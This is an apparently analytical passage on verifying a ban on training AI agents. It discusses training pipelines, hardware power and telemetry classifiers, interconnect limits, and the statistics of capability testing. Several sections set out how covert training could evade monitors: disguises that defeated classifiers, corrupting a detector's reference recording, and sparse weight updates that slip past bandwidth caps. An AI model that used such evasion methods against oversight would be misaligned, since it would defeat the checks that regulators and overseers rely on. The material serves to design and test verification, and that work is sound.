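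Imitation training, in which the model copies fixed examples, requires different tests from reinforcement learning. Older methods suit imitation because they look for unusually high probabilities on a known text. Liu and colleagues found that these methods reached an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.65 on reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. An auditor would therefore need both kinds of test, as well as some of the suspected examples.

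### What a clean record supports

If inspectors find no multi-step attempts in the rollouts, no long sessions in the sandbox logs and no rewards that depend on later events, they can reasonably conclude that the declared runs contained no substantial agentic reinforcement learning. This conclusion applies only to the runs and dates they examined, and only if the records are genuine.

Examining a model's finished weights can give inspectors more reason to suspect a developer, but it can't prove that the developer complied. If an audit of 2,000 suspected tasks finds nothing, the developer may still have trained the model on other tasks, or trained it too briefly to leave a detectable trace.

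A model with a clean training record may still perform well as an agent. Amazon's model already completed 74% of the retail tasks before its first agent stage. A check limited to reinforcement learning would have found only single-answer training up to that point. The imitation examples probably account for part of that score, so inspectors would have to examine them too. The single-answer training may also have contributed.

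## How far tool training and agent training are the same

Developers' technical reports show how much tool training and agent training overlap. Amazon's model was already a fairly good agent before its first stage of agent training. If that is common, even an honest training record may not show whether a developer has built a tool or an agent.

### How developers order the stages

Several developers now introduce agent data long before any stage with "agent" in its name. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek added this data during mid-training to make the model better at programming. Mid-training comes between pre-training and the later stages, and the model still learns to predict the next token, but on more carefully chosen text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The institute added recorded agent sessions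 at the start of a mid-training phase of about 1.9 trillion tokens, along with long documents, reasoning problems and code.

DeepSeek then trained more than ten specialist models in different fields. Each one imitated examples and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method Amazon used in its agent stages. To combine the specialists, DeepSeek used distillation, in which a new model writes its own attempts and training moves its predictions towards those of the specialists. Training minimises

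*L = w₁D(π, E₁) + … + wₙD(π, Eₙ)*

where *π* is the new model, *Eᵢ* is the *i*-th specialist, *D* measures how far apart their predictions for the next token are, and *wᵢ* is the importance of that specialist. The formula contains no reward. A rule against rewarding multi-step attempts would therefore cover the training of an agent specialist, but not the distillation that passes its skill to the final model.

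The Abu Dhabi institute used an even quicker method for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. It trained five specialists from the same starting weights, in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Then it merged them by arithmetic. For most of the weights, the merged value is

*W = W₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₖ) / k*

where *W₀* is the starting value and the *τ*s are the changes made by the *k* specialists that altered that weight. The merge takes a few minutes. The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains and also improved at command-line tasks, for which the institute had trained no specialist.

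A developer could cheat by secretly training an agent specialist and merging its weight changes into a declared model, without producing any rollouts at the declared site. Baker and colleagues suggest a rule that every change to the weights must come from gradients. Checking that rule would at least show inspectors that the merge was not training, and they could then ask for the records of every specialist that went into it.

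| Model | Where agent sessions first appear | Reinforcement learning | How the skills come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Mid-training | Separate specialists | Distillation |
| *K2-Horizon*, 375 billion parameters | Mid-training | Five specialists | Merged weights, then more imitation |
| *K2-Horizon*, 32 and 36 billion | Mid-training | None | Imitation only |
| Amazon's model | Imitation stage, if not in the public base model | Seven stages in a row | One model goes through every stage |

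Some developers mix tool and agent tasks in the same training stage. In the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the "Coding RL" stage combines problems from an online judge, which marks programs automatically, with repairs to whole software repositories, where the model reads logs, runs tests and edits files. For *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot applied reinforcement learning to general, coding and agent tasks, and the agent attempts were up to a million tokens long. Under a tool-only rule, both developers would have to separate the permitted tasks from the forbidden ones.

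Even a developer that did this could end up with an agent. Skill at giving single answers may carry over to multi-step tasks, the ordinary training data may contain agent sessions that the model learns to imitate, and a model that learns to use permitted tools may also learn to work in a loop.

### Skill that carries over from single answers

A model that has learned to solve hard mathematics problems has practised breaking a problem into parts, checking its work and abandoning a method that fails, all of which an agent needs to do. Some developers use mathematics and code to prepare models for agent training. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) describes a mid-training stage called "agentic seeding", in which the model trains on text that includes mathematical and programming problems before it sees any recorded searches for its own task. The Abu Dhabi institute found that its smaller models learned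 coding better after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

It is harder to say how much single-answer training alone adds to an agent's score. Amazon's results give a rough upper limit. Chang and colleagues report that after the single-answer stages, Amazon's model scored 35.0% on MCP-Atlas, a test of multi-step tool use. Zhipu's own finished version of the same base model scored 35.9%. Amazon's first agent stage then raised its model's score to 42.8%. But Amazon's model had already imitated millions of agent examples, so nobody can tell how much of the 35.0% came from training on mathematics and programming.

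Other experiments give conflicting results even on simpler kinds of transfer. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one model's average score on logic puzzles from 9% to 24%, and another's to 21%. But the second model's score on short programs fell from 67% to 30%, so a verifier shouldn't assume that mathematics training always improves performance on long ones.

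*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) further supports the idea that skill carries over. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained on single answers also did well when they had several turns, while models trained over several turns did well only in that setting. But the paper's argument applies to tasks in which earlier turns add little information. The result may not apply to an agent repairing software, which gets much information from each error message.

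Agent training can also improve skills that a tool uses. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) took Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained versions of it only on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The paper's reinforcement learning method produced the highest average scores of the versions tested on both competition mathematics (87.7%) and graduate-level science questions (53.4%). Training the model to imitate recorded household sessions lowered the science score by 6.9 points. Tool training and agent training seem to draw on some of the same abilities, but the training method affects how much transfers.

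Comparing successive commercial models doesn't resolve this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, from one model to the next, the rating in programming contests rose from 3289 to 3471 and the score on Deep-SWE, a test of software engineering by agents, rose from 54.4% to 74.2%. Better reasoning may have helped the agent, or DeepSeek may have improved the two abilities separately.

### Agent sessions in ordinary training data

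There is much better evidence that models can learn to act as agents by imitation. The Abu Dhabi institute used no reinforcement learning on its models with 32 and 36 billion parameters. After mid-training, it trained them on about 270 billion tokens of demonstrations, which it had generated mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For most of this stage, it didn't even remove the sessions that ended in failure.

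The table compares results on two sets of agent tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 covers command-line work, and τ³-Banking covers customer service for a bank.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's 32-billion model | None | 62.6% | 24.1% |
| Institute's 36-billion model | None | 58.6% | 26.8% |
| Institute's 375-billion model | Five specialists | 70.2% | 34.0% |
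| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort (OpenAI) | Not published | 53.2% | 17.7% |

The two smaller models therefore beat a commercial model on these tests without any reward for multi-step attempts. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on the demonstrations took roughly 5 × 10²² operations, about half the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty. But the institute's models became agents by copying models that other companies had trained, in Kimi K3's case with agentic reinforcement learning, and not through single-answer training. An inspector who saw the training data would recognise the agent sessions in it.

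Amazon's figures also suggest that a model can have much of its agent skill before the stage meant to teach it. Before the coding-agent stage, Amazon's model solved 65.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. That stage raised the score to 67.8%, but it fell back to 65.6% after the two final stages. Zhipu's version of the same base model scored 50.6%. In the earlier imitation stage, about a fifth of the tokens Amazon's model learned from came from recorded coding sessions. The general agent stage may also have contributed, since Chang and colleagues report no SWE-bench score from before it. They call imitation "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", although they didn't test the same pipeline without the agent sessions.

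These examples involved an enormous amount of recorded work, and a few recorded sessions would probably achieve less. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a small number of demonstrations speeds up multi-step reinforcement learning, but that the reinforcement learning "remains essential for generalization". According to *Plan Before Search* (2026), one reason demonstrations help is that reinforcement learning on search tasks fails when the model lacks a more basic skill the task depends on, and imitation can supply that skill. A small model can produce suitable demonstrations, so a developer doesn't need access to a stronger one.

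The developer may not have to train the part of the system that plans either. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) describes a scientific agent that leaves high-level planning to a general model such as DeepSeek-V3 or Claude. The designers trained only a smaller model to write code, call tools and recover from errors, because they thought it could learn these routines from limited data. If they are right, inspectors might find a little agent training in a small model, while most of the system's competence came from a large model sold as an assistant.

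Legislators could forbid developers from training models to imitate agent sessions, as well as from rewarding models for them. The ban would have to cover mid-training, and probably pre-training too, because people publish agent sessions on the web and developers collect them with the rest of their data. A developer could filter out text that alternates between commands and results. The filter would also remove some ordinary technical writing, such as a programmer's account of fixing a server, which can also teach a model something about working in steps.

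### Training with permitted tools

An assistant that can search the web or run a short calculation is still a tool by most definitions. Searching and calculating make its answers more accurate, so a tool-only rule that prohibited them would be hard to defend. But a developer that trains a model to search well has to let it read one result before choosing the next query, which is already a short agent loop.

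Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems while running Python code. The training took 510 steps on 64 chips. Although its purpose was narrow, the paper reports that the model also did well on agent tasks that involved other tools. Similarly, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to search begin to break questions into parts, recheck earlier findings and plan what evidence to collect.

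Some developers deliberately train models to use tools in general. Kuaishou trained its Keye-VL model on tools from more than 150 simulated domains and randomised the tools' names so that the model wouldn't just memorise particular tools. A developer of office assistants has a good reason to train this way, because every customer has different software. The same training also makes the model better at operating whatever a scaffold connects to it.

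Mathematics can involve long sequences of actions too. When DeepSeek tested its V4 models on formal proofs, it gave them a proof checker and a search engine and allowed up to 500 tool calls per problem. Almost everyone would want to permit models to do mathematics, but a model that works through hundreds of failed proofs is doing it the way an agent would.

A limit on the number of tool calls in each training attempt would separate a quick look-up from a long search. With a limit of five, developers could still train useful assistants, but a typical successful attempt in Amazon's search stage would be illegal. The limit would achieve less if models trained on short attempts can also manage long ones. *A Practitioner's Guide* reports that agents trained in simple environments show promising results in more complex ones, which is some reason to doubt that the limit would be effective.

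### What long tasks may still require

Training on long attempts seems to teach something that models don't easily learn elsewhere. Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared models before and after multi-step reinforcement learning in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). In one set of tests, they put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations and scored the next action. They used FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the best move can be calculated exactly, and DeepCoder-MT, a programming task with tests.

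The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in programming. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake just before the model's turn, the result reversed.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model chose the better action, after a mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
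| Original model finished the task after a mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model finished the task after a mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |

A simple model shows why recovery has such a large effect on long tasks. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at each step with probability *e* and recovers from it with probability *r*. Its chance of completing a task of *T* steps is about

*(1 − e(1 − r))ᵀ.*

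If a model has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, recovering from 90% of mistakes instead of 50% raises its success rate from 95% to 99% on a five-step task and from 13% to 67% on a 200-step task. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern. The trained models had a clear advantage when they could take many turns, but under a tight limit on turns the advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

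They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's actions on Terminal-Bench. The original model gave the individual actions nearly as high a probability as its own, but the trained model was much more likely to combine them into a successful session. The original model could therefore already produce most of the actions an agent needs, and the multi-step training made it reliable at combining them. A scaffold that checks each step and returns to an earlier state after an error might provide some of this reliability without any training, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that.

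These are small models and fairly simple tasks, so the results may not hold for a model a hundred times larger. Still, leading companies behave as if multi-step training were necessary. DeepSeek maintains its huge sandbox platform, and Moonshot redesigned its systems so that Kimi K3 could train on million-token attempts. They would have little reason to pay for this if training on mathematics problems produced equally good agents. If the best agents continue to need multi-step training, developers will continue to produce environments and rollouts that inspectors can recognise.

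### Scientist AI

A developer that wants to prove it is building a tool could choose a training objective that no agent developer would use. The best-known proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

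Scientist AI would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could account for the available data. Another part uses those theories to answer questions, and gives each answer a probability. In simplified form, the probability of answer *a* to question *q*, given data *D*, is

*P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, θ) P(θ | D)*

where the sum covers the possible theories *θ*. A theory counts for more if it fits the data better, and the system remains uncertain when good theories disagree. Training should bring the system's stated probabilities close to this result. In agentic reinforcement learning, by contrast, training raises the expected reward for changing something in an environment.

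An inspector could probably distinguish these objectives by examining the training code and data. Training a Scientist AI would not require simulated shops or computers in which the model pursues goals, or a score for the state it leaves them in. A Scientist AI would also treat a person's statement as something to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it. Agent transcripts in the data would then be evidence about how agents behave, but inspectors would have to check that the trained system used them that way.

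Someone could still use the finished system in an agent, despite the different objective. A scaffold could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest using Scientist AI as a safeguard alongside an agent, where it would estimate whether a proposed action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. A verifier who had confirmed the training objective would still need to check how people used the system.

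Companies would also have to accept the Scientist AI design. Almost all commercial models come from pipelines like those of DeepSeek and Amazon, and Scientist AI has no comparable record of useful products. Requiring Scientist AI would make a tool-only rule easier to verify, but governments would be asking developers to replace a working method with one that may be less effective.

### An experiment that would settle the question

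To find out how far permitted training produces agents, researchers could build a model without any multi-step training and test it on long tasks. They could start from one of the 380 checkpoints the Abu Dhabi institute has released, choosing one from just before mid-training, when the institute began to add agent sessions deliberately. The institute has also released much of its training data, so researchers could search the pre-training data for agent sessions that were already there.

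They would then make two copies of the model and train the first only on single answers in mathematics, science and programming. The second would get the same amount of training, but part of it would be on long attempts at tasks in simulated computers. They would test both with the same good scaffold on the same tasks, some of which should take hundreds of steps. A third copy, trained to imitate a few thousand recorded agent sessions, would show how much a small leak of agent data into training adds.

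If the single-answer model performed almost as well as the one with multi-step training, a clean training record would be weak evidence that a developer has no agent. Legislators would then have to limit models' general ability or control how people run them. If the single-answer model failed on most long tasks while the other succeeded, training records would be much stronger evidence, and a ban on multi-step training would prevent most of what advocates of tool AI fear. If a few thousand sessions were enough to make the two models perform equally well, inspectors would need to focus on the training data, including mid-training data.

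The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger models, because skill may carry over more easily as models grow. A result from a model with 32 billion parameters might not apply to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

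## What hardware measurements reveal about training

Inspectors can learn a great deal from training files, but only if the developer hands over genuine ones. Some researchers hope that inspectors could learn enough from the chips alone, by measuring their power use, temperature or data traffic and inferring what kind of work they are doing, a method called workload classification. A developer might accept a meter on a power cable more readily than an inspector reading its training code.

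To verify a tool-only rule, hardware measurements would have to distinguish training from inference, and the training of agents from other training. Experiments published in 2026 had fairly good results on the first task, at least on small numbers of chips, but none tested the second.

### Why training looks different from inference

During inference, a chip only runs the model forwards. Reading a prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy, because the chip can process many tokens at once. Generating an answer takes one step per token, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

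Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which accounts for the threefold difference between training and inference in the earlier estimates. An operator can spread this extra energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it. The optimiser then updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power use briefly dips.

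A large training run repeats this cycle on thousands of chips in step. The chips calculate, then stop to exchange gradients, so the power draw of the whole site rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such rhythm because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times. It also needs much less traffic between groups of chips, since a group can receive a prompt and return an answer as text, whereas groups in a training run exchange gradients, which contain a number for every weight in the model.

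None of these signs is enough on its own. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 ways of running models without training them and found that 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic typical of training. They therefore built a classifier that also uses changes in the signals over time.

### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips continuously report basic readings such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200 data-centre chip. They made 1,404 recordings: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

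The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Using 30 seconds of readings, it classified chips as training or not training with 98.2% accuracy, and it misclassified other work as training 3.06% of the time. When nobody had disguised the work, a classifier with examples from eight chip models also worked almost perfectly on a ninth model for which it had no examples.

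Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they developed 20 families of disguises, some of which slowed the chips, while others imitated other programs or mixed training with permitted work. After each round, they added the new disguises to the examples the classifier learned from. To estimate how well it would handle a new kind of disguise, they left one family at a time out of those examples and tested the classifier on it.

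The classifier detected most disguises, and it detected those that used several chips in one server at least 99.6% of the time. The disguises that were hardest to detect came from the last round, in which the evader could study how the classifier worked. The classifier detected 43–87% of that disguised training when it had not seen the particular disguise before, and all of it once it had.

All this assumes that the readings are genuine. A developer that controls the software on its chips could replace the real readings with ones recorded during harmless work, so the scheme needs either protected chips or a measurement that the developer can't alter.

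### A probe on the power cable

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

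Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways to disguise training. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth, which hides a light form of fine-tuning among ordinary inference, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the brief power dip of the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Since they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, the improvement is weak evidence of how well the probe would detect a new one. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69% on the models for which they measured it.

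A later experiment suggests caution about using such classifiers elsewhere. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of the model processing prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the three runs, and a verifier would not have known in advance which error to expect.

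### Comparing a chip with its declared work

In Kimpson's own method, the verifier records the developer's declared work and later flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need examples of forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this approach because a cheating developer would have to imitate one particular kind of work, which is harder than merely not looking like training. In their version, inspectors get temporary access to the code during the recording to check that the chip is doing the declared work.

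Kimpson recorded the electric current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. A detector learned from recordings of the chip reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test on a separate day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

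The weak point is the reference recording, because a developer who secretly trains a model during it can cause the detector to accept training as normal. The detector would then miss later training while raising no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would have no sign that anything was wrong. If inspectors instead forget to record one kind of declared work, they soon notice the mistake, because the detector usually raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work.

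Inspectors can test the detector by running some training themselves and checking that the detector responds, but this isn't always enough. In one of Kimpson's tests with a corrupted recording, the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them over several days, and use test cases that resemble permitted work as closely as possible.

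An alarm in this scheme means only that the chip did something undeclared. An undeclared physics simulation would trigger it too, so someone has to investigate before accusing the developer of a violation.

### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds excellent for a single chip. If the same rate applied to a site with 100,000 chips, the verifier would receive

*100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour,*

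or about three every second. No inspectorate could investigate them individually.

The real figure could be much higher or lower. Kimpson's false alarm came while the chip was idle, and the test day included less than half an hour of declared inference. That inference produced no false alarms, but the period was so short that the 95% upper bound is still 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across the site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, would also wrongly flag about 3,000 of 100,000 compliant chips in any 30-second window.

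Pooling the alarms would help, because large training runs need many chips at the same time. Suppose the site is divided into 100 groups of 1,000 chips. At Kimpson's rate, each group would produce about 1.9 false alarms a minute. If these were independent, the chance of a group producing 15 or more in the same minute would be about two in a billion. A verifier that investigated only clusters of at least 15 would investigate false alarms about once in ten years across the whole site. A hidden run on all of a group's chips would set off hundreds of alarms at once.

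False alarms probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an update to the software that serves customers could change the current on every chip within minutes. A hidden run on ten chips would also stay below the threshold, but the same ten chips would keep raising alarms, so the verifier could find them by combining evidence over time.

### One meter for a whole data centre

Rather than putting a probe on every chip, a verifier could measure the power of the whole site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a simulation to find out whether the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run would still be visible. Their method, which comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, follows a rhythm as it gradually speeds up or slows down. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five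 minutes of data, and the meter needed to take only two readings a second. (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power differently, to limit how much computing a site could have done rather than to identify its type.)

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to hide the rhythm of training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid a large share of the runs. The strongest variation escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, so the researchers combined the evidence from a whole day.

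For each window they calculated *p*, roughly the share of innocent windows that look at least as much like training. They converted this into a score,

*e = 1 / (2√p),*

and multiplied the scores together as the day went on. A window with *p* = 0.5 gives a score of about 0.7, which lowers the total, while one with *p* = 0.01 gives a score of 5. The average score of innocent windows is 1, so if the windows are independent, the running product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 would be enough to raise the alarm, since 5⁵ = 3,125.

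With this test, the verifier caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day and raised three false alarms in 2,000 days with no hidden run. Running the test longer would have caught almost none of the remaining 13%. In a small experiment with real training, disguising a run this way required 93% more computation to reach the same result. Another disguise, which the verifier always caught within six hours, required 267% more.

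These detection rates come entirely from simulated power data. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal. The method would also flag permitted training, which is a serious limitation for a tool-only rule because developers would still be allowed to train tools.

### No experiment has included reinforcement learning

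None of these four studies tested reinforcement learning, and none tried to distinguish the training of an agent from any other training.

| Study | Measurement | Training tested | Inference tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip | Ordinary training and fine-tuning, with disguises | Language, image and speech models |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | Fine-tuning, with disguises | Reading prompts, without generating text |
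| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a simulated data centre | Training in which all chips work in step, with disguises | Simulated customer requests |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | Fine-tuning of a small model, with disguises | Reading prompts and generating text |

The omission matters because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed four phases of each training step, and only the weight update involves a backward pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that generating rollouts takes most of the time.

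Developers arrange rollouts and training in different ways. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a system in which the same chips alternate between the two. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a small group of machines updates the weights while a larger group generates rollouts. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which trains a model to operate desktop software, runs the desktops on ordinary processors. Some attempts take more than 40 minutes, so training continues with the finished ones instead of waiting for the slowest.

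When rollouts run on their own chips, a classifier would be right to label those chips as doing inference. The backward passes, which use extra energy, run on other machines, perhaps in another building. Scher and Thiergart expect such sensors to give much the same readings whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, a probe's readings probably wouldn't show whether an answer went to a customer or to a scorer in a training run.

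The smaller group of training chips should be easier to detect, because it still performs backward passes and updates. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the meter detected training even when training made up only 20% of the computing load. But that training had a steady rhythm, whereas a reinforcement learning run may have to pause between updates to wait for rollouts. Measuring how much this weakens the signal would require an experiment.

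Even perfect detection of training would not show whether the system being trained is a tool or an agent. The update performs the same kind of arithmetic in Run A (single-answer training) and Run B (200-step training). Any visible difference would probably come from the rollouts, because an agent pauses while its tools run and then reads the results. A server that handles many attempts at once can fill those pauses with other work, so the difference might disappear.

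Workload classification would be most useful at sites that declare no training. If governments extended the earlier idea of licensed clusters by requiring all training to take place in them, verifiers could use probes to check that other sites did only inference. Those sites could still generate rollouts for a forbidden run, so inspectors at the licensed clusters would have to find out where the training data came from.

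### Limiting the connections between chips

A verifier could limit what chips can do together instead of trying to interpret what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, in person and by camera, without seeing any code. Each pod could still run models that answer customers' questions, but the pods couldn't efficiently train one large model together.

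For example, to train Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, a pod has to send about 810 gigabytes after every batch of training data if each gradient takes two bytes. A batch takes about 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs a connection of roughly 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, it needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text a second, around 1.5 million times less.

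Scher and Thiergart account for methods that allow training to be spread across pods by assuming that the pods exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. Training would then need about 13 megabytes a second, still far more than inference. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, which would make such training about 100 times slower. Loading the Llama model at that speed would take 75 days, so they would let operators switch on a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

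The limit would work much less well against reinforcement learning, because a pod that generates rollouts doesn't need to exchange gradients. It sends text, which the limit deliberately allows, and receives new weights after each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99% of the weight changes in a typical step are too small to survive rounding. Leaving them out reduced the data that the training chips sent to the rollout chips by a factor of more than 100, without changing the weights the rollout chips ended up with. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about the same size.

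With a hundredfold saving, an update to the Llama model would take about 18 hours at Scher and Thiergart's limit. That would severely delay training if every step had to wait for it. However, the developer could send new weights whenever the fast connection was on and collect rollouts from slightly outdated versions of the model in between. Training this way would probably be less efficient, but the limit wouldn't prevent it.

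A developer could also do the whole run inside one pod. At the speed assumed earlier in the compute accounts, 128 H100s would take about 23 days to perform 10²³ operations, the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. They would finish the calculations for Amazon's first agent stage in less than two hours, not counting time spent waiting for sandboxes. Smaller pods would slow such training, but they would also make it harder to serve large models to customers.

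Scher and Thiergart warn that limits on connections may not slow training much if most of the computation goes into generating data with a model, as is largely the case in reinforcement learning. The limits are therefore better suited to stopping someone from training a new base model than from turning an existing one into an agent.

They rate the limits as highly feasible within two years with slightly modified networking equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also considers external limits achievable in the near term, but calls restrictions built into the chips speculative.

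### What on-chip mechanisms could add

Mechanisms built into the chips could make the readings trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: the developer must be unable to alter the readings at their source, the chip must sign them so nobody can substitute others, and the monitoring software must prove that it is the approved version. With these protections, a verifier could monitor many chips without attaching a probe to each.

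Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has suitable counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Secure counters would make compute accounting more reliable but wouldn't show what the operations were for.

A more ambitious design adds a guarantee processor, a second chip in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything going into and out of the AI chip. It could record hashes of the training data and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. This would be more useful for enforcing a tool-only rule, because it could tie the computation to particular files. Inspectors would still have to examine those files for multi-step attempts and rewards, but the developer could no longer show them files from a different run.

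*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts secure counters and guarantee processors at the research stage, with no working prototypes as of April 2026. The H100 can already prove some facts about the software it runs, but this feature did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, as all large training runs are. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one type of guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

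## Whether tests can show that a model cannot act autonomously

A verifier who can't tell from chips or files what a developer was training could test the finished model instead. The testers would put it in a scaffold, give it long tasks and see whether it completed them. Outside organisations already test leading models this way, and they need no new hardware. But a tool-only rule requires evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is difficult to get.

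When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a confusing instruction, left out a tool or stopped the attempt too early. Elicitation means removing such obstacles by improving the prompts and the scaffold or by training the model further. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know when they have finished elicitation.

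In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. A project called Naptime then ran the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A verifier who saw only the first results would have had no sign that the model could do so much better.

### What a run of failures proves

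Suppose a model has a probability *p* of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with those failures, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.*

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success probability *p* is about 3%. A model that succeeds on average once in every 50 attempts could therefore fail all 100 and be wrongly judged incapable.

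A success rate this low can still matter, because a developer can run a model many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.*

Testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row to show that 1,000 attempts would have no more than a 5% chance of producing a success. How much a rare success matters depends on the task. If a program can check the answers, as with much software, a developer can throw away 999 bad attempts and keep the good one. A developer can't do this with an agent that negotiates contracts, because its failures affect other people before anyone can discard them.

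Test attempts are also rarely independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, describes how an agent built on GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers therefore learn little about other tasks by repeating one many times. If they make ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or can't do each task, they have only ten independent observations. If every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent attempts would give.

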